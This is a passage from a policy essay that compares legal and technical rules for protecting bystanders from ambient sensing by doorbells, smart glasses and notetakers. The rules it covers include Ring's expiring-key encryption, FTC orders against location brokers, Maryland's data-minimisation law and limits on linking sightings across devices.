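Consumer groups can fill part of this gap by suing companies without waiting for a victim. Bergt reported in *Smart Glasses* (25 November 2026) that Germany's federation of consumer organisations had taken Ray-Ban to court over data protection. According to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026), the federation has begun separate proceedings against Meta. Unlike a single bystander's objection, such cases can change what a company sells to everybody.

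The vagueness of the balancing test is a problem even for a well-resourced plaintiff. The Cologne court accepted Meta's interest in training on users' posts, although only 7% of German users in a later survey wanted Meta to do so. Hamburg weighed Meta's interest in training on bystanders' pictures and rejected it. The operator applies the test first and has a strong incentive to find in its own favour. If an authority disagrees two years later, it can order the company to delete the route it compiled for Ana, but others may have seen it by then.

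## Which rules could do what individual consent cannot?

Courts, regulators and a few companies have already limited sensing in ways that don't depend on the sensed person's consent. Each of these limits could become a general rule. The rules would differ in whether they protect people who never agreed to anything, whether they cover what an operator infers as well as what a device records, who can enforce them, and what useful sensing they would prevent.

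### Liability for reuse

The Otter ruling let people without accounts sue a notetaking company over what it allegedly did with their words after recording them. Legislators could go further and make any operator that uses a recording for its own purposes, such as training a model, liable to everyone in the recording. Private lawyers would enforce the rule, which could change behaviour before any verdict. Baird Holm already advises companies that use notetakers to review the vendors' contracts and settings.

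The burden on vendors looks modest. Otter could still transcribe meetings, though it would have to get its training speech elsewhere, probably by paying people for it. But the rule covers only reuse, so a vendor that trains no models but lets its customers search one another's transcripts might escape it. Somebody would also have to decide whether a search for a lost dog serves the operator's purposes or the neighbours'. Reuse is also hard to detect from outside. The case against ConverseNow relied on the company's own website and privacy policy, so a vendor that published less about its training would be harder to sue.

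### Limits on linking

Clearview's settlement with the ACLU restricts who may search its face database, and it protects people who have never heard of the company. A similar but broader rule would forbid operators to link sightings of a person across different owners' devices, except under a warrant or in defined emergencies. Such linking is what makes Ana's twenty clips revealing. The rule would also cover software that tracked her by her coat or her walk, which the Illinois biometric law misses, because it would apply whatever features the software used to match her.

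A ban on linking data would not stop an operator from drawing conclusions from a single device. One camera opposite the clinic that films Ana every second Thursday shows the pattern without data from any other device. The rule must therefore also limit purposes, so that an operator can't use a clip recorded to guard a door to study who visits the clinic. Such limits are practical to build. When a Ring owner shares snapshots of a wildfire with Watch Duty, Ring stops the sharing after 24 hours unless she extends it, and stops it in any case when the fire is over.

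Checking compliance would be the hard part. Ring (2025) said it could not list every camera that had detected a particular face, even if police compelled it to. That is reassuring about the current design, but outsiders can't easily verify the claim, and Ring is free to change the design. A statute could require operators to log every search that crosses owners' accounts and let auditors inspect the logs.

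The main loss would be the ability to trace missing people, such as a man with dementia who has wandered off. An emergency exception could allow those searches. Searches for dogs or smoke could continue because they don't track people.

### Consent rules that work as bans

Illinois's written-consent rule effectively bans Familiar Faces there, and any stranger whose face a company scans can sue. But the rule covers inference only when it starts from a body measurement listed in the law. It also denies blind people and people with prosopagnosia, who can't recognise faces, a feature that could tell them which friend is at the door. Legislators who want a ban could write one openly and exempt these users, which a consent rule can't easily do because the visitor would still have to consent.

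### Warrants for pools

*Chatrie* treats obtaining even two hours of a phone's location data as a search. A statute could apply the same principle to any pool, requiring police to get a warrant before an operator searches many owners' devices for a person. It could also give the sensed person the right to object, which *Chatrie* may not give Ana. Montana addressed another gap in the case law in 2025, when it became the first state to forbid government agencies to buy sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

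A warrant rule covers inference well, since a judge can consider what the combined data would reveal. But it doesn't cover searches that an operator runs for itself. Defendants enforce it by asking courts to exclude evidence, so someone the police looked at and dismissed would probably never find out. Investigators would face some delay, with an exception for emergencies. The rule would not have delayed the Providence investigation, because the neighbours volunteered their videos.

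### Ring's expiring keys

Google stopped answering geofence warrants for Location History after it moved the records to users' phones. An operator cannot search, sell or hand over readable data it does not hold. Ring has adopted a weaker version of this idea, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), which it announced in August 2026 and began rolling out gradually in September. Amazon says TAKE will become the default for all Ring customers.

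Ring's technical paper *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes a system in which each camera belongs to a small group of devices that can all derive the same encryption keys. The group includes the owner's phones and a "cloud member" that Ring runs.

1. The camera encrypts its video with a key that changes every five minutes, which makes 288 keys a day.
2. Ring's cloud member derives the same keys inside an enclave, an isolated computer that Ring's staff can't log into.
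3. When a feature needs some footage, the enclave releases the keys for that period to the service behind the feature. The service decrypts the video, analyses it and wipes the keys from its memory.
4. Once a key is 24 hours old, the enclave runs the secret behind it through a one-way function and discards the original. Ring keeps no backup, so it can't rebuild the key.
5. The owner's phone keeps its own keys. If she plays a clip from last week, her app sends Ring the keys for that clip, and Ring discards them when it has finished. Ring can't fetch keys from the phone by itself.

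Under this design, owners can still use AI to search their clips and get written descriptions of them, because Ring's software can read the footage for a day, and later if the owner's app supplies the keys. Ring offers a stricter optional mode, end-to-end encryption, in which the cloud member leaves the group and Ring never holds a key, so Video Search, video descriptions and cloud-based alerts all stop. Owners also can't give relatives access to the camera, but they keep live view, playback and continuous recording. Ring's *Using legacy video end-to-end encryption (E2EE)*, which covers an earlier version of this mode, lists 22 functions that owners gave up, including person detection and Familiar Faces.

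Ring's paper does not mention Search Party. Under the rules it describes, the software could search any clip less than a day old unless the camera's owner has turned the feature off. For an older clip, the owner's app would have to send the keys, which Ring says happens only as a result of something the owner chose to do. A neighbour's report of a lost dog is not the owner's choice. If Ring applies its design strictly, a search in December will no longer reach a clip of Ana from July.

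But deleting a key doesn't delete the data the software extracted from the video while it had the key. A saved face template or description of a woman in a grey coat stays searchable for as long as Ring keeps it. Ring also runs the analysis in its ordinary services, outside the enclave, though it says it is exploring ways to change that. Cameras too old to encrypt their own video send it to Ring, which encrypts it on arrival.

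Privacy campaigners disagree about how much TAKE helps. In *Cold TAKE*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) grant that it may add a "speed bump" but say it falls far short of the privacy people should demand from doorbells. Fight for the Future, the group behind *Ring = ICE*, calls it "a big security improvement" but still advised Americans to switch off their Ring cameras at Halloween. TAKE protects old footage much better than it restrains a search that Ring wants to run today.

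A law that required operators to lose access to bystanders' footage after a day would protect Ana without her agreement, and it would need little enforcement. A thief who broke into the archive could not read older footage, and neither could a detective with a warrant. Police would sometimes lose evidence they need. If a woman reported that her husband had assaulted her on the porch a week earlier, and he owned the camera, Ring could not supply the video.

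### Rules for clinics, courts and schools

In 2016 NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital paid $2.2 million to settle a federal case over letting a television crew film two patients, one of them dying, without their permission. The settlement made the hospital responsible for other people's cameras. A clinic can go further and require visitors to put away their recording devices as a condition of entry. Federal courts prohibit photography during criminal proceedings, and many schools have banned phones.

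When a place sets the rules, people don't need to negotiate permission person by person and device by device. One rule at Ana's clinic covers every patient and every device, and a receptionist can enforce it as long as she can tell camera glasses from ordinary ones. She can also make exceptions, for instance for a patient who wants to record his doctor's instructions or whose only prescription lenses are in smart glasses.

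Such a rule doesn't restrict inference, and it applies only inside the building, so a doorbell across the road can still film who goes in. Lawmakers can extend protection beyond the building. The Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024) forbids companies to use a geofence within 1,750 feet of certain health facilities to identify or track people in connection with their health data. The ban covers only facilities where at least 70% of the services concern mental health, or where at least 70% concern reproductive or sexual health, so a general practice would fall outside it. A doorbell is not itself a geofence, but an operator would come close to using one if it drew a virtual boundary around a clinic and used software to find everyone filmed within it.

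The owner of a place may also be the one who wants to watch. A pharmacy is unlikely to ban its own cameras.

### Rite Aid and the location brokers

Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, the company built a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of poor quality, without telling shoppers. The software produced thousands of false matches and sometimes flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Employees followed people, searched them, called the police and accused them of theft in front of their families. False alarms were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

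Rite Aid settled in December 2023 under an order that banned it from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. The ban did not depend on the consent of shoppers, who had never given it. To address the errors, the order also lets Rite Aid use such systems again only if it tests them, tells people when it enters them in a database, and investigates their complaints. Those duties would help Ana if software recorded a stranger's visit to a fertility clinic under her name.

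The FTC's power comes from a statute against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The second condition is harder for the FTC to prove when a customer could have read the terms, but it is easy to prove for a pedestrian.

Proving injury is harder. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC announces proposed consent orders related to location data*, a judge rejected the FTC's first complaint against the location broker Kochava because it did not adequately allege that selling people's precise locations was likely to cause them substantial harm. The FTC amended its complaint, and Kochava eventually settled.

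In its cases against location brokers, the FTC focused on what the data could reveal. It charged X-Mode with selling location data that could be used to track people to medical clinics and places of worship. According to the FTC, the final order bars the company and its successor from sharing or selling sensitive location data. Another broker, Mobilewalla, had collected data from the automated auctions that sell advertising space. The FTC barred it from collecting data from those auctions for any purpose except bidding. This purpose limit protects phone users who had probably never heard of Mobilewalla.

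These orders bind only the companies that signed them, and their terms can change with the commission's membership. The National Law Review's *FTC Bars Kochava from Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026) reports that the Kochava order of May 2026 lets the company sell sensitive location data with people's express consent. Compared with the X-Mode order, it has a shorter list of sensitive places, no ban on using the data, and no requirement to tie deletion to a business purpose, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Orders can also come too late. Hunton's *FTC finalizes orders against data brokers over sensitive location data* notes that the broker Gravy Analytics reportedly suffered a data breach days before the FTC finalized the order against it.

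### Maryland's minimisation rule

Maryland's privacy act sets a stricter standard. It took effect in October 2025 and became enforceable in April 2026 (Manohar and Grimm, 2025, *What You Need to Know About Maryland's New Data Privacy Law*). A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service "requested by the consumer to whom the data pertains" (quoted in Hogan Lovells, *Maryland legislature passes comprehensive data privacy bill*). Collection of sensitive data must be strictly necessary. According to Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance*, a better privacy notice doesn't make unnecessary collection legal, and companies may not sell sensitive data even with consent.

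The act's wording could help bystanders a great deal. It defines a "consumer" as any resident of the state outside her working role, whether or not she is a customer. Ana has requested nothing from Ring, so on a literal reading no data about her can be necessary for a service she requested. The act also treats any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's health status as health data, so a route that an operator used to infer Ana's medical visits would qualify. Her location to within 1,750 feet is a separate kind of sensitive data.

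Ring would have at least three replies. First, when it only stores a homeowner's clips, it can say that it is a processor working for her, and she is far below the act's threshold of 35,000 people. That defence is weak for Search Party, because Ring chose its purpose. Second, Ring could argue that Ana made her walk public, since the act excludes information that a company reasonably believes a person has made available to everyone. The exclusion doesn't cover biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge, so it would help a pool that tracked people by their coats more than one that tracked them by their faces. Third, the act treats measurements taken from a video as biometric data only if the company made them to identify a specific person, and Ring could deny that it does this with strangers' faces.

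Byte Back traces the Maryland rule to sections 101 and 102 of a federal privacy bill that never passed. The bill grouped them under the heading "Duty of Loyalty". A duty of loyalty only to customers would favour the homeowner over Ana, but Maryland's version avoids this by tying necessity to a request from the person the data describe. The same condition could make the rule very restrictive, because a literal reading would forbid almost anything an operator does for a device owner with data about someone else, including the dog search.

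### Approval by vote

Since 2018, Oakland, California, has required its police to get the city council's approval before they acquire or use surveillance technology, so a single council vote applies to everyone on the street. The police must publish a policy for each system and report on it every year, and residents can sue if the city breaks the rules. Seattle and other local governments have similar ordinances.

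These ordinances mostly govern public agencies, and private networks can get around them. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that New Orleans police had been receiving live face-recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a private network of more than 200 cameras, although a city ordinance allowed such searches only for specific suspects in violent crimes. A council could extend the idea to private operators, for example by requiring Ring to get its approval before turning on Search Party in the city. Whether the approval covered inference would depend on what the council asked about.

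Votes can also loosen rules, as in March 2024, when San Francisco's voters let the police try new surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy for approval. A majority could also outvote the clinic's patients, so collective approval is safer when it supplements a fixed limit than when it replaces one.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Protects someone who never agreed? | Reaches inference? | Who can enforce it? | Useful sensing it costs |
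|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for reuse (Otter) | Yes | Training yes, searching uncertain | Anyone recorded | Training on real conversations |
| Limits on linking and purpose (Clearview) | Yes | Yes, if it limits both | Whoever the statute names, with access to logs | Tracing missing people, unless exempt |
| Opt-in biometrics (Illinois) | Yes | Only from listed body measurements | Anyone scanned | Recognising visitors, including for blind owners |
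| Warrants for pools (*Chatrie*) | Only against the government, and perhaps not without a new statute | Yes | Defendants, usually after a charge | Some speed in investigations |
| Keys that expire or never reach the operator (Google, Ring) | Yes | Limits the raw material, not conclusions already saved | Mostly the design itself | Little under TAKE, AI search under end-to-end encryption |
| Rules set by places (clinics, courts, schools) | Yes, inside | No | Staff at the door | Patients' own recordings, unless exempt |
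| Minimisation and unfairness (Maryland, FTC) | Yes | Yes | Regulators | Possibly any feature that only the device owner wanted |
| Collective approval (Oakland) | Yes, unless the majority outvotes her | If the vote covers it | Councils, and residents where they can sue | Whatever voters reject |

### Ana's day under two of the rules

The first possible rule would forbid linking people across different owners' devices. Ring's software could still check the twenty clips for a lost dog, but it would not be allowed to match the woman at the third door with the woman at the twelfth. The software would therefore create no record of Ana's route that could be leaked or misread. A neighbour opposite the clinic would still have a clip of her going in, and detectives could still collect clips and compare them by hand.

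In the pub, the friend's watch can still summarize the conversation, but an app that receives the summary can't link it to the doorbell recordings. The picture from the glasses may still go into Meta's training data, because training a model on it doesn't link it to other sightings of Ana. Liability for reuse would have to cover that use.

Suppose instead that all twenty doorbells use TAKE. Ana passes the twelfth door at ten past two on Thursday. Ring's software can read that clip for about 24 hours, and for most of that time it can read the other nineteen as well. If Ring built a feature that followed people and turned it on by default, TAKE would not prevent it from compiling her route. By Saturday, Ring cannot read the clips unless the owners' apps send it the keys. A detective who arrives on Monday has to ask twenty neighbours for their clips, and any of them may refuse.

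Ring could also never read footage of two of Ana's fortnightly visits at the same time, so the footage alone would not reveal the pattern. Her face template might reveal it, because Ring keeps unnamed faces for longer than a fortnight and TAKE's schedule for deleting keys does not cover templates. TAKE does not apply in the pub, since neither the watch nor the glasses are part of Ring's system.

### Is analysing data a form of speech?

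Limits on linking and reuse face a constitutional objection that warrant requirements don't. Pharmacy records show what individual doctors prescribe. Vermont once barred pharmacies from selling these records for drug marketing, and barred drug companies from using them that way. The Supreme Court struck the law down 6–3 in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The majority thought creating and sharing information could be speech, and that Vermont had singled out one message and one group of speakers, since researchers and others could still use the same records. An operator could likewise argue that working out where Ana went is creating information, and that a state can't forbid it just because it dislikes the result.

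Clearview made this argument against the Illinois biometric law and lost twice at an early stage, before a state judge in 2021 and a federal judge in 2022. Both judges accepted that its face search involved some protected expression. But they found that the law restricted a technique regardless of the message, so they applied the more lenient test that the Ninth Circuit later used for Oregon's recording law. Clearview could still copy and share photographs as long as it didn't measure the faces without consent. Both cases settled, so no appeals court has decided the question.

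*Sorrell* gives drafters a reason to write broad rules. The majority suggested that Vermont's law would have been easier to defend if it had allowed disclosure in only a few narrow situations, as federal medical-privacy rules do, instead of targeting marketing. A general ban on linking people across owners' devices is therefore probably safer than a ban on linking them for advertising. Exceptions weaken such a ban, and the most sympathetic ones, such as finding lost children, depend on the purpose of the linking. A state would do better to base exceptions on emergencies, which courts already recognise under the Fourth Amendment, than on a list of favoured uses. The Vermont case did not involve people who had been tracked without knowing it, so a state defending Ana would have a stronger interest than Vermont had in protecting doctors from salesmen.

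### Lost uses, large companies and weak enforcement

Some rules would end useful sensing. End-to-end encryption on every camera would stop Ring from checking for smoke near a wildfire, and an Illinois-style rule takes face recognition away from the people who most need it. These losses are good reasons to prefer rules that govern what happens to data after it is collected. A blind woman whose glasses read her a label or warn her of a step loses nothing if the operator may not keep the picture for training or match it with others. Owners could also still volunteer footage, since Amazon says they can share videos even under end-to-end encryption, the strictest setting.

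Regulation may also entrench the companies that already have the largest pools of data. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the GDPR came into force. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors for European visitors, but they were more likely to drop small vendors than Google or Facebook, and concentration rose by 17%. Most of these changes faded by the end of the year, though they lasted in advertising. In ambient sensing, a rule against sharing data between companies would leave Amazon free to search its own doorbells while stopping a smaller rival from combining its data with others'. Restricting sharing between device owners instead would keep Amazon's size from giving it an advantage. Exempting small firms would help less if the threshold counts people, as Maryland's does, because a small doorbell company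 could reach 35,000 people through passers-by alone.

Weak enforcement is the most serious of these objections, and the launch of Familiar Faces offers a rough test of it. Ring held the feature back in Illinois, where anyone can sue, and in Texas, where only the attorney general can sue, but that office had already won $1.4 billion from Meta. It launched in Virginia, which also requires consent for biometric data but whose attorney general has no comparable record. Maryland, whose act had taken effect two months earlier, was not on Ring's list of exclusions either. Differences in the laws' wording may explain part of this, but Ring stayed out of the two states where breaking the biometric law had already cost another company hundreds of millions of dollars. Operators would probably not redesign a doorbell to comply with a minimisation rule unless it allowed private lawsuits or carried penalties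 on that scale.
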